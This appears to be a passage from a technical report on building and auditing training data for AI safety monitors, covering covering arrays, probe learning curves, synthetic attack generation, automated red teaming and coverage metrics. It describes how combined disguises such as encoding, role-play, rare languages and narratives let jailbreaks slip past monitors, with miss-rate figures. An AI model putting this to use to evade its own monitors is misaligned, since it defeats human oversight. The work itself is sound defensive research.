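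These percentages describe the failures people found, and Kuhn and Reilly warn that those may have been the easy ones to find. A bug that needs seven conditions could stay hidden for years. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* supports this concern, suggesting that bugs which are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Some server reports, however, listed settings that may have had nothing to do with the failure, which would make the count too high. The medical-device sample also leaves out 233 of the 342 recalls, because their records had too little detail.

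Kuhn adds later results for the database MySQL, the operating system NeoKylin and a second set of Apache failures. These fit the same pattern, with no failure involving more than six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports.

One study avoided the problem of hidden bugs by comparing covering arrays with exhaustive testing. NIST had written 36,626 tests covering every combination of the chosen values for the interface through which programs read and change web pages. According to Kuhn, 1,818 tests that covered all four-way combinations found all 72 failures, while tests that covered only pairs or triples found 27.

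The pattern probably has to do with how people write programs. A program often fails because it takes a wrong branch, and most branches depend on few variables. NIST's guide reports that of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74.1% used one variable, 93.7% used at most two and 99.3% used at most four. A trained monitor combines thousands of activations into a score instead of checking a list of short conditions, so the software results are weak evidence of how many properties an attacker has to combine to get past it.

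### Whether the guarantee applies to a monitor

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive" for software, while acknowledging that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect. A covering array of strength t is certain to expose a failure if the factor list includes the properties that cause it, at most t values are needed to trigger it, and it happens every time those values occur together, but all three conditions are doubtful for a monitor.

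Listing the right properties can be hard even in software. Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the browser bug reports was unique to one report, so a tester would have had trouble listing them in advance. Attackers make this harder by looking for properties that nobody has listed.

An ordinary covering array also ignores order, which can matter when an attacker builds up to a request over several turns or applies several disguises to the same text. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for software that depends on the order of events. A *sequence covering array* can help. In an example from Kuhn, six events have 720 possible orders, but ten tests can include every ordering of any three events, possibly with other events in between.

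It is also unclear why a monitor's failures should depend on only two or three values. Suppose a monitor flags any attack with a score above 0. A plain request scores 4, and each of three disguises (a rare language, a role-play and a long surrounding text) lowers the score by 1.5. An attack scores 2.5 with one disguise, 1.0 with two and −0.5 with all three. The monitor catches every attack that uses two disguises but misses the one that uses all three, even though each disguise has the same effect whether or not the others are present. A pairwise array might include that triple but is not guaranteed to.

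*RACC* (2026), a method for measuring the coverage of safety tests for language models, provides some indirect evidence that jailbreaks rely on unusual combinations. On one set of prompts, adding jailbreaks increased the measured coverage of concept combinations by 26.78%, while adding the comparison prompts increased it by 13.22%. This doesn't show how many concepts a successful jailbreak needs.

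The developers in the example could have seen the problem in the scores, which fall steadily as disguises accumulate. *TestifAI* (2026), a testing method for deep learning systems, makes the related criticism that covering arrays ensure a diverse set of tests but don't predict how a model will behave on combinations with more changes. Developers of monitors can learn more from their tests by recording scores rather than only passes and failures. They can then use fractional factorial designs, which are meant for estimating how much each factor lowers the scores.

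Text is most likely to break the condition that a failure must recur. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei argue in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that we can be confident software works for combinations in tests it has passed. This is reasonable when the listed properties determine what the program does. One of Kuhn's examples is a find-and-replace function that failed when the search text and the replacement were each one character long. Presumably, any two characters would cause this failure.

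"Role-play" and "French" are much looser descriptions, so two French role-plays about fraud can have the same value for every listed factor and share almost no wording. If a monitor misses 10% of such attacks, a single test has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The developers would need 29 independent attacks of that kind to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### What short tests missed in M3-Test

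*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what covering arrays and other short tests miss in models that answer questions about images. A user might send a blurred photograph with a mistyped question, and a model that can handle either problem alone may fail when they occur together. Wan and Wang used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 image variants, 20 question variants and 400 joint variants for each of 1,500 questions. They ran every variant on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, so they could check exactly what a shorter test would have missed.

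A tester can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after 400 tests or after 25, depending on how they define the factors. If the image variant and the question variant are two factors with 20 values each, covering all pairs takes all 400 joint tests. If the tester instead splits each variant into the kind of change, with five values, and its strength, with four, there are four factors and 25 tests can cover all pairs.

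One of the failures shows what the shorter test can miss. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or when some letters in the question were replaced by similar-looking characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. With two factors, this failure is a pair, so full pairwise coverage is certain to include it. It becomes a four-way combination when there are four factors, and an array of 25 tests includes only 25 of the 400 possible combinations.

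Such failures were rare but affected many questions. The two strongest models in the study were Qwen2.5-VL, which passed the original question and all 40 single changes for 540 questions, and Qwen3-VL, which did so for 658. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of its 540 questions, and Qwen3-VL on 25.8% of its 658, although fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed. An average failure rate would have made the models look much more reliable than they were.

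Testing only the strongest changes missed some failures. Among the questions that also passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, 14.1% and 11.4% failed some other joint test. After 100 tests in which the image and question changes had equal strength, the figures were 8.1% and 7.1%.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable questions each method found.

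| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Tests that most often defeated the other models | 80.0 | 80.2 |

Covering arrays did better than random selection, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than testing the strongest changes first. An array spreads its tests evenly, while these failures were concentrated in particular combinations. A developer with results from earlier monitors should therefore use them to decide what to test first. Those results are a less reliable guide to attackers, who can change their methods when the old ones stop working. The changes in this study were accidental errors, so it provides little evidence about how quickly an attacker would find a model's weaknesses.

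Wan and Wang reran the failed M3-Test cases on the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again, so most of the failures were not random. But a combination of changes that caused a failure on one question usually didn't cause one on another. Blur with keyboard errors had the highest failure rate of any combination in both models. It caused failures in only 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases where the model had passed each change separately, so a single test of that combination would usually have found no failure.

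### Why one example is not enough for training

When a test exposes a software bug, an engineer can fix the faulty code for every input that uses it. A single training example has a much smaller effect on a monitor, because training adjusts the monitor's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples, and one example among 400,000 barely changes that average.

Even if the monitor learns to flag the example, it may do so for the wrong reason. Suppose the only encoded role-play in the training set is about fraud and includes a conversation with a bank manager. The monitor could learn that encoded role-plays about fraud are harmful, or that bank managers are a sign of harm, or it could memorise the text. All of these fit the example equally well. An engineer testing software makes up for having only one case by understanding the code, but a classifier has only the data to learn from.

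In *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) recommend measuring what training data contain because the data in effect program the neural network. They also note that running a faulty line of code doesn't guarantee that a test will reveal the fault. Similarly, including an attack in the training data doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect it.

A very small array makes the problem worse. In the 30-row array, each topic appears with each form of request only once, so each pair has only one combination of rendering, structure, output and channel. If a developer generated 1,000 differently worded attacks from each row, each pair would still have only that one combination.

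In NIST's notation, a covering array with index λ contains every combination at least λ times. The developer can make one by repeatedly shuffling the numbering of the values, rebuilding the 30 rows each time, and combining the results. Ten shuffled arrays give 300 rows in which every pair appears at least ten times, usually with different values for the other factors. The developer can then generate several attacks from each row, but has to experiment on the monitor to find out how many are enough.

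### Combining a covering array with a search

A covering array also fixes the test cases in advance, whereas attackers adjust theirs as they go. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) dealt with a similar problem in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* by using a covering array to choose starting points for a search. Their system, Sim-ATAV, tested a simulated self-driving car that used a neural network to recognise vehicles and pedestrians.

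Tuncali and colleagues used a test scenario with 13 discrete factors, such as the colours and models of nearby cars and whether there was fog. It also had three continuous factors: the starting positions of two cars and the walking speed of a pedestrian. They reduced each continuous factor to four values and generated a pairwise array. The array covered all 2,562 pairs of values with 47 of the 31.25 billion possible combinations.

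After simulating the 47 cases, Sim-ATAV chose the one closest to the boundary between a safe drive and a collision. It kept the colours, car models and fog fixed and varied the positions and walking speed by *simulated annealing*, a search that makes random changes and keeps those that improve the result. Early on, the search also accepts some changes that make the result worse, so that it doesn't get stuck too soon. After at most 50 simulations, Sim-ATAV moved on to the next closest case, until it had used 200 simulations in all.

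Tuncali and colleagues looked for near misses and very slow collisions, because serious crashes were easy to produce in this scenario. Over 20 trials of each method, the covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest on average to the boundary between a miss and a collision. The covering array followed by random changes to the continuous factors came second, and 200 entirely random scenarios came last.

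Developers could test a monitor in a similar way. They could generate an attack from each row, pick those that score just above the threshold for flagging, and have a language model reword them until the monitor misses some. This would test many wordings of each selected combination instead of one. But wording is harder to search than walking speed, because a small change to a sentence can change its meaning. The developers would have to check that each reworded attack still asked for something harmful. A search that keeps the listed values fixed, as Sim-ATAV's did, would also test only the combinations already in the array.

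## How many examples each kind of attack needs, and where generating models fall short

A covering array specifies which combinations of values to generate, but a monitor usually needs several differently worded attacks for each combination. How many it needs depends on *transfer*, meaning how well a monitor trained on some kinds of attack detects a kind it was not trained on. If a monitor trained on English role-plays also catches French ones, the developers need only a few French role-plays. The most detailed measurements come from Checkervarty, who trained activation probes on between 10 and 590 generated conversations and recorded how quickly the probes improved as the number of conversations grew.

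### Learning curves for three monitoring tasks

Checkervarty's probes had three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, such as a conversation about a serious illness; detecting replies that could harm a person; and judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction. The fourteen test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total, and each set covered a different kind. The four sets for the high-stakes task covered chatbot conversations, clinical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of an AI agent using software tools.

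Four language models wrote the training conversations, half of which had the property the probe had to detect. In one version of the experiment, the prompt only defined the task and gave an example. In another, it also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, and each request asked for one kind in turn. For each sample size, Checkervarty usually repeated the training on eight random samples, so that one lucky sample would have little effect on the results.

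With the detailed prompts, the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies mostly stopped improving after 110 to 350 training conversations. The instruction probes kept improving until at least 350, and with two of the four generators they were still improving at 590. Cutting the training data from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 on the first two tasks, but by 0.08 to 0.21 on the instruction task.

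To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with a formula:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after training on n conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls its steepness. The important number is m, the *half-gain size*, which is how many conversations the probe needs to make half of its total improvement. For example, if L is 0.50, U is 0.90, m is 20 and k is 1, the probe reaches 0.70 after 20 conversations, 0.80 after 60 and 0.86 after 180. In this case, getting nine-tenths of the improvement takes nine times as many conversations as getting half.

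The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. The task and test set explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), while the generator, the prompt and the model whose activations the probe read explained less than 10% combined. On a third of the curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable than any single estimate.

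### Why one task needed more data

To find out why the instruction task needed so much more data, Checkervarty trained three sets of probes for each test set. One set learned only from the matching kind of conversation, another from the full mixture, and another from the mixture without the matching kind. Probes that learned only from the matching kind improved quickly on every task, with median half-gain sizes of 7 to 11 generated conversations or 9 to 17 real ones. The tasks differed mainly in how much the other kinds helped. Three statistics measure this:

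- **R** is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. If every kind is equally useful, R is 1. If there are six equally common kinds and none helps with the others, only one conversation in six is useful, so R is 6.
- **G** is the improvement from the mixture without the matching kind, as a share of the improvement from the full mixture.
- **T** is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same dataset.

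| Task | Training data | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situations | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
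| Following instructions | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Each figure is a separate median, so R isn't exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

On the high-stakes task, probes got 95% of the improvement without seeing any examples of the kind they were tested on. On the instruction task, they got only 67% with generated data and 51% with real data. By Checkervarty's estimate, poor transfer accounts for much of the gap in half-gain size between the instruction task and the other two: 79% with generated data and 66% with real data. The number of kinds of conversation can't be the main reason for the gap, although the instruction task had six and the others had four. If it were, R would have been about 4 on the high-stakes task instead of close to 1.

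Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. One kind of instruction failure was refusing a harmless request. Probes trained on real examples of these refusals did little better than guessing on the other five kinds, but probes trained on the other five got 85% of the improvement on refusals. A developer who wants to use fewer examples of one kind of attack should therefore test how well training on the other kinds prepares a monitor for it, and not only the reverse.

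### Estimating the need from transfer

T is the easiest of the three statistics to measure, because it takes only a generated dataset with each example's kind recorded. Checkervarty proposes using it to estimate R when there are K kinds:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The formula is a straight line from R = 1 at perfect transfer (T = 1) to R = K at no transfer (T = 0.5). For the instruction task with generated data, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. The measured median across test sets was 6.3 (the table's 5.3 is the median across individual runs). A developer who relied on the formula would have generated less than half the data needed to reach the half-gain point.

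The formula worked better on real data, where T was 0.59, the estimate was 5.1 and the measured median was 4.7. Its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured values on twelve of fourteen test sets with real data and eight of thirteen with generated data. One of the test sets outside that range had a measured R of 32, far above the supposed maximum of 6.

On all three tasks, the formula's median estimate was too low with generated data, and T was higher for generated conversations than for real ones. T may have been higher because one model wrote all the kinds in similar wording, which made them more alike than real conversations are. Developers who have even a few dozen real examples of each kind should measure T on those as well.

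### Applying the figures to attacks

Checkervarty varied what the probes monitored and the kinds of conversation they saw, not the ways attackers disguise requests, so applying its results to attacks is an inference. The upper figure of 17 conversations is still a starting point for the six-factor worked example. Covering every pair once takes at least 30 attacks, so including every pair 17 times takes at least 30 × 17 = 510. The developers could get these 510 attacks from 17 shuffled versions of the 30-row array. Including every triple 17 times would take at least 150 × 17 = 2,550 attacks, and writing 17 for each of the 5,400 full combinations would take 91,800.

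However, 17 examples gave only half of the possible improvement. Getting nine-tenths of it would take 153 examples per pair if k is 1 in the learning-curve formula, or 51 if k is 2. The minimum would then be 4,590 or 1,530 attacks. Only about half of Checkervarty's 17 conversations had the property the probe was meant to detect, so the developers might need fewer attacks than these figures suggest, but they would also need harmless near-neighbours.

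Results from probes that detect actual attacks suggest that 17 examples can be far too few. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 1,928 short attacks and 41 multi-turn ones, and the probe they selected still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks. They also tested two styles of attack that were absent from the training data: known jailbreaks applied automatically to short requests, and requests that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro hid inside a narrative. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed by two of their probes, trained on the same data.

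| Attack style | Training examples | Selected probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 1,928 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 41 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Known jailbreak | 0 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Request hidden in a narrative | 0 | 42.5 | 47.6 |

The selected probe transferred very well to known jailbreaks and badly to narratives. The linear probe did badly on both, missing most of the jailbreaks even though its false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts was slightly higher (1.05% against 0.7%). It averages its scores over the whole text, so the extra text in a jailbreak may have diluted the signal from the request. So the number of examples a style needs depends partly on the monitor's design. Checkervarty used a single probe design in all the experiments, which therefore could not show this.

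Other researchers have also found large differences between tasks. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues (2026), who found that the way developers generate a probe's training data has an effect that "varies greatly by behaviour". They concluded that closing the gap between domains may take much more diverse data. Checkervarty also cites Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes for truthfulness were as accurate with 10 examples from each dataset as with 800.

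Fine-tuned classifiers have far more weights to adjust than probes, so they may need different numbers of examples. Sharma and colleagues trained versions of their classifiers on different amounts of data and measured how many attacks each caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. Those trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. Adding more kinds of transformation, such as translation or a jailbreak template, also generally helped, even with only a quarter of the training data. Larger input classifiers had less trouble with transformations absent from their training data.

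These experiments do not give a number of examples per transformation, but the size of a published dataset allows a rough comparison. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes 1,259,451 records, 2,940 subcategories of content and 46 languages. An even spread would give about nine records, including harmless ones, for each combination of subcategory and language. That is near the low end of Checkervarty's range even before dividing the records by any other factor, so a monitor trained on these data has to rely heavily on transfer.

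Developers can measure how many examples each kind of attack needs by training their own monitor on increasing numbers of them and testing it on new attacks of that kind. Checkervarty treated performance as level once doubling the data raised the AUROC by no more than 0.01. For a deployed monitor, a better measure would be the miss rate for each kind of attack at the threshold the company will use.

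### Rare values and repeated ideas

A language model asked for varied attacks may use some values much more often than others. If it chose evenly among the 5,400 combinations in the worked example, 150 attacks would miss, on average, only about 0.5 pairs out of 278. If it instead used encoded English in only 2% of attacks, the probability that a given attack paired encoded English with a particular topic would be 0.02/6, or about 0.0033. The probability that none of the 150 attacks did so would be (1 − 0.0033)^150, or about 0.61.

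On average, the 150 attacks would then lack between three and four of the six pairs that combine encoded English with a topic, and about ten of the 21 pairs that include encoded English. Averaging 17 examples of each of those six topic pairs would take 5,100 attacks, instead of the 510 that a planned array needs.

A dataset as large as 400,000 attacks would contain these pairs anyway, with each topic appearing in encoded English about 1,300 times. But many of those attacks might be near-copies. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked a small version of GPT-5 for 200 batches of five exam questions, without showing it its earlier questions. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The rate was only 4% when they asked for sustainable packaging ideas instead.

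Their remedy has three parts. The model estimates how obvious each idea is, and the system discards the obvious ones. The system also rejects any idea too similar to one it has already accepted. Before each batch, it rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, overused themes and the categories with the fewest examples. In a comparison over several runs, this reduced near-duplicates from 5.6% to zero. This is unsurprising because the system rejected ideas using the same similarity threshold that defined a near-duplicate. Two other findings are better evidence. The result held when Lingo and Chhajer measured similarity with a different model, and the ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in every run, compared with between 2 and 17 for ordinary prompting. Neither removing duplicates nor changing the prompts was enough alone.

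Developers can also set quotas by choosing the values before the model writes each example. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes an algorithm that picks a combination of categories, has a model write several scenarios for it, chooses one at random and has a critic check that the finished example fits. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training monitors on a company's own policies, also samples values along several dimensions to avoid repetitive output. A developer could take the combinations from the rows of a covering array, so that the model would not determine their proportions.

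Quotas don't always produce enough examples of each kind. Checkervarty's detailed prompts asked for each kind of conversation in turn, but one kind ended up with only 1 to 8 positive examples. In that kind, the user asked about a text and the reply either answered plainly (positive) or exaggerated (negative). The models that labelled the finished conversations by kind may have mislabelled the plain answers as another kind, in which a reply correctly follows a passage. Developers should count the finished examples, because counting requests would have hidden this shortage.

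Another option is to use many generators. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a set of monitors for AI agents, used 74 openly available models to write its training examples. Checkervarty's results suggest the benefit varies. Combining conversations from four generators helped on the high-stakes task but made little difference for harmful replies. On four of the six instruction test sets, the combined data did worse than data from one of the generators alone.

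### Unrealistic examples

Even a well-balanced set can differ from real conversations in ways the list of factors doesn't cover. Checkervarty's probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on real conversations of the matching kind. When trained on generated conversations of the same kind, they levelled off at a median AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the task. Adding more generated conversations did not close this gap.

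*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to generated prompts being too cleanly worded and too similar in style. A monitor can look accurate on such prompts but do worse on real users' messages. The paper's generator therefore imitates the style of real prompt collections while working through a grid of attack patterns.

Better prompts can recover much of the lost accuracy. For six test sets, Checkervarty had the language model Claude Opus 5 read the real conversations and write five generation prompts. The resulting AUROC differed by up to 0.23 between prompts for the same test set, although the half-gain size barely changed among prompts that stayed close to the original conversations. Developers may see smaller gains in practice, because Claude had read the conversations that Checkervarty later used for testing, and developers can't show a generator future attacks.

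Rewriting real text is another way to keep its variety. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compares chats that a model rewrote from real ones with chats that a model wrote freely. The rewritten chats were slightly more diverse than the originals and much more diverse than the freely written ones, which formed dense clusters. Developers have few real attacks to rewrite, but they usually have many real, harmless conversations. They could keep the length, layout and typing errors of these conversations and change only what the user asks for.

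*Fence* (2026), a method for training small monitors, has one model generate examples while another tries to tell them from real ones. This should make the generated attacks more realistic. It also makes them more like attacks the company has already collected, so the method is unlikely to produce new kinds.

The harmless examples need to be realistic too. If all the attacks come from a language model and all the harmless conversations come from people, the monitor can score well in training by detecting text written by a language model. Generating the two in pairs makes this shortcut less useful. For every harmful subcategory in HaloGuard 1.0, the generator also wrote harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes similar pairs. Languages in HaloGuard 1.0's data also appear in both harmful and harmless examples, so the monitor can't treat a rare language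 as a sign of harm.

### Refusals and wrong labels

Filtering out refusals can unbalance a dataset, because a generator is likely to refuse some topics more than others. Suppose developers request 1,000 attacks on each topic, and the model refuses 5% of the fraud requests and 60% of the weapons requests. After filtering, they have 950 fraud attacks but only 400 weapons attacks, and weapons may be the topic they care about most. They need to keep requesting weapons attacks until 1,000 remain after filtering.

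Formatting errors can have the same effect. In one of Checkervarty's experiments, the model Llama-3.3-70B gave messages invalid roles, which made about two-thirds of its candidates unusable.

Labels become wrong when a rewritten attack loses its harmful meaning. A model asked to hide a request for malware in a story might produce a harmless story about a hacker, which still carries the label "harmful". To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues had a model check that the answer to each narrative was harmful. When preparing their test attacks, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model answer both the original and rewritten requests, and discarded the rewritten version if the two answers had too little in common. Developers could apply the same check to training data.

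Attacks written by people can lose their original meaning too. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from their bounty programme and gave them to a helpful-only model without classifiers. Only about 16% got an answer with at least half the expected detail, probably because the participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers. A developer who labelled all of those prompts as successful attacks would teach the monitor to flag many harmless questions.

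Errors in test labels make a monitor's miss rate misleading. If 5% of the "attacks" in a test are harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 5%. HaloGuard 1.0's developers reviewed the attacks it seemed to miss on public benchmarks and judged most to be mislabelled, although that conclusion favoured their own model. Checkervarty had disputed labels in two test sets audited by Claude Opus 5, which rejected about a fifth of them in one set and a sixth in the other. Most of the errors in the second set came from labelling the user's request instead of the assistant's reply.

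Checks on individual examples can also miss harmful data that someone has deliberately written to pass them.

### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming can look for examples the current monitor gets wrong instead of filling quotas. Checkervarty tested this by having four language models write conversations intended to fool a probe, and a separate model label each one. When that label had high confidence and differed from the probe's, the conversation went into the training data along with a minimally edited version with the opposite label, unless a filter flagged its wording as too predictable. Checkervarty then trained a new probe and repeated the process for ten rounds.

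Giving the attacking models a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets raised the AUROC by 0.12 on the instruction task, by 0.05 on the high-stakes task and by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. When they knew only the task, the gain on the instruction task was about 0.04. The best red-teaming result on each task was no better than ordinary prompting with the best generator. Red teaming helped most when somebody had already listed the kinds of conversation to look for, so a good list was still necessary.

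Automated attackers can also keep producing similar attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) compares methods that train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful attacks. With the earlier methods, the model ended up writing prompts in a single category of harm. A new method that adapts as the search proceeds still found attacks in only 6 of 11 categories. Running a separate search for each topic would be a simple safeguard.

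More elaborate searches don't necessarily find better attacks. Kramár and colleagues first built a system that repeatedly revised each attack using feedback, but it did not do significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for one narrative. In another automated search, some of the apparent successes were prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring had counted a missing response as a successful attack, so Kramár and colleagues changed the scoring to count it as a failure.

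## Auditing a finished training set

The models that generate the examples don't always follow instructions, and filters remove some kinds of attack more than others, so developers should check what the finished set contains. They tag each example with its value for every factor and estimate how often the tags are wrong. They then calculate what share of the combinations of values appears in the set, list the missing ones, and compare the set with attacks from an independent source.

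### Tagging the examples

Developers who chose the values before generation can use them as a first set of tags. But a model may have written a role-play in standard English when the prompt specified misspelled English. A second model can read each finished example and tag it again, and a person should check any example where the two sets of tags disagree.

To estimate the model's error rate, a person tags a random sample without seeing the model's tags. If the model got the rendering wrong in 10 of 200 attacks, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. A random sample contains few examples of rare tags, so the person should also check a few dozen examples of each tag.

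A tagger with a 5% error rate can hide a complete gap in coverage. Suppose the training set for the six-factor example has 1,000 attacks about weapons, none of them in encoded English. If the tagger gets the rendering wrong 5% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four values, it will wrongly tag 1.25% of these attacks, about 12 or 13, as encoded. With only 100 attacks about weapons, the chance of at least one false encoded example is still 72%. Real taggers also tend to confuse particular values, such as role-play and fiction. If all the errors went to one wrong value, the 1,000 attacks would include about 50 false examples of it.

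Developers can correct a count for these errors if they know how often each kind occurs:

r = (a − e) / (s − e)

Here a is the share of attacks with the tag, s is the share of true examples that get it, e is the share of other attacks that get it by mistake, and r is the estimated true share. If 20 of the 1,000 weapons attacks have the tag "encoded English", s is 0.95 and e is 0.0125, then r is (0.02 − 0.0125) / (0.95 − 0.0125) = 0.008, so only about 8 of the 20 are true examples. This estimate is rough, because the number of false examples could easily be 6 or 19 instead of 12. When a combination has a low count, reading all its examples is safer.

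Errors also accumulate across factors. If each of an attack's six tags has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 26% of attacks have at least one wrong tag. About 10% of tag pairs and 14% of tag triples contain an error.

### Calculating coverage

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues point out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the t-way combinations, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. *Combinatorial coverage* is that proportion:

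CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

D_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the dataset D, U_t is the set of all valid t-way combinations, and the bars mean the number of combinations in a set. The table describes a tiny training set and two attacks from an independent source, using three factors with two values each.

| Attack | Language | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | English | Plain question | Short |
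| Training 2 | English | Role-play | Long |
| Training 3 | French | Plain question | Short |
| Independent A | English | Plain question | Short |
| Independent B | French | Role-play | Short |

The three factors have 12 pairs of values. Each attack contains three pairs, but training attacks 1 and 3 share one (a short plain question), so the training set contains 8 different pairs. Its coverage is therefore 8/12, or 67%. The missing pairs are a French role-play, a long French attack, a long plain question and a short role-play.

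The same three attacks contain only 3 of the 8 triples, or 38%. Coverage usually falls as t rises. For example, NIST reports that one set of tests for spacecraft control software covers 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 54% of five-way combinations. A coverage figure therefore means little without the value of t.

### Comparing the set with independent attacks

Coverage counts every missing pair equally, although attackers may use some pairs often and others never. An independent set of attacks shows which missing pairs people have used. The set could come from a bounty programme or incidents at another company, but the people who wrote the attacks should not have seen the training data or the list of factors.

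Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a measure for comparing two datasets, which later work calls *set difference coverage*. For an independent set T and a training set S, it is:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The symbol \ means "except those also in", so the top of the fraction counts the combinations in T but not in S. A result of 0 means the training set contains every combination in the independent set, and 1 means it contains none.

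In the table, the independent attacks contain six pairs, and the training set lacks two of them (a French role-play and a short role-play), so SDCC_2(T, S) is 2/6, or 33%. With the sets swapped, four of the eight training pairs don't appear in the independent attacks, so SDCC_2(S, T) is 4/8, or 50%. For a monitor, the 33% is more worrying because attackers used those two pairs and the training data lack them. The 50% may only mean that the developers have collected very few independent attacks.

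Developers should also count the attacks that contain a missing pair. Suppose 200 independent attacks contain 240 different pairs, and the training set lacks 12 of them, so the set difference coverage is 5%. If each missing pair appears in only one attack, at most 12 of the 200 attacks (6%) contain a missing pair. But if one missing pair is encoded English in an uploaded file, and 60 of the attacks use it, at least 30% of the attacks contain a missing pair, while the set difference coverage is still 5%.

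vtnsi's *CODEX*, a free Python package from Virginia Tech, calculates both kinds of coverage and lists the missing combinations. NIST (2024) links to it alongside a separate tool for comparing how often combinations occur.

### The rotated-digit experiment

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether set difference coverage could predict a classifier's errors. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images at each angle.

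Cody and colleagues described each image with four factors. The first three were which digit it showed, whether that digit has a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9 do), and the image's average brightness in four bands. The fourth came from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, plotted the images on a square, divided the square into 25 regions, and used each image's region as its value for the fourth factor. With four factors, each image contains six pairs of values.

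All the figures in the table except the angles are percentages.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Images with a missing pair | Accuracy on images with no missing pair | Accuracy on images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 49 | 18 |
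| 60° | 27 | 7 | 15 | 21 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 7 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 9 | 28 | 32 | 21 | 9 |

The network's accuracy on upright images was 99%. At every angle, it did much worse on images that contained a pair missing from the training data. At 45 degrees, for example, it classified only 18% of these images correctly, compared with 49% of the others. An audit that picked out the images with missing pairs would have found the hardest part of the test set before anyone ran the network.

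However, the share of test pairs missing from training predicted overall accuracy poorly. It was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, although accuracy was 95% at one angle and 20% at the other. The share of training pairs missing from the test images rose steadily as accuracy fell, and Cody and colleagues based their claim of a correlation on this second measure. It is harder to use for a monitor, because if developers add a kind of attack that nobody ever tries, the share of training pairs missing from real attacks goes up, but the monitor may be no worse.

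The share of images with a missing pair also rose at every step, which is a reason to count affected attacks as well as pairs. But even this count would have understated the problem. At 45 degrees, accuracy was only 49% on images whose pairs all appeared in the training data, so most of the fall from 99% happened among images that the audit would have passed.

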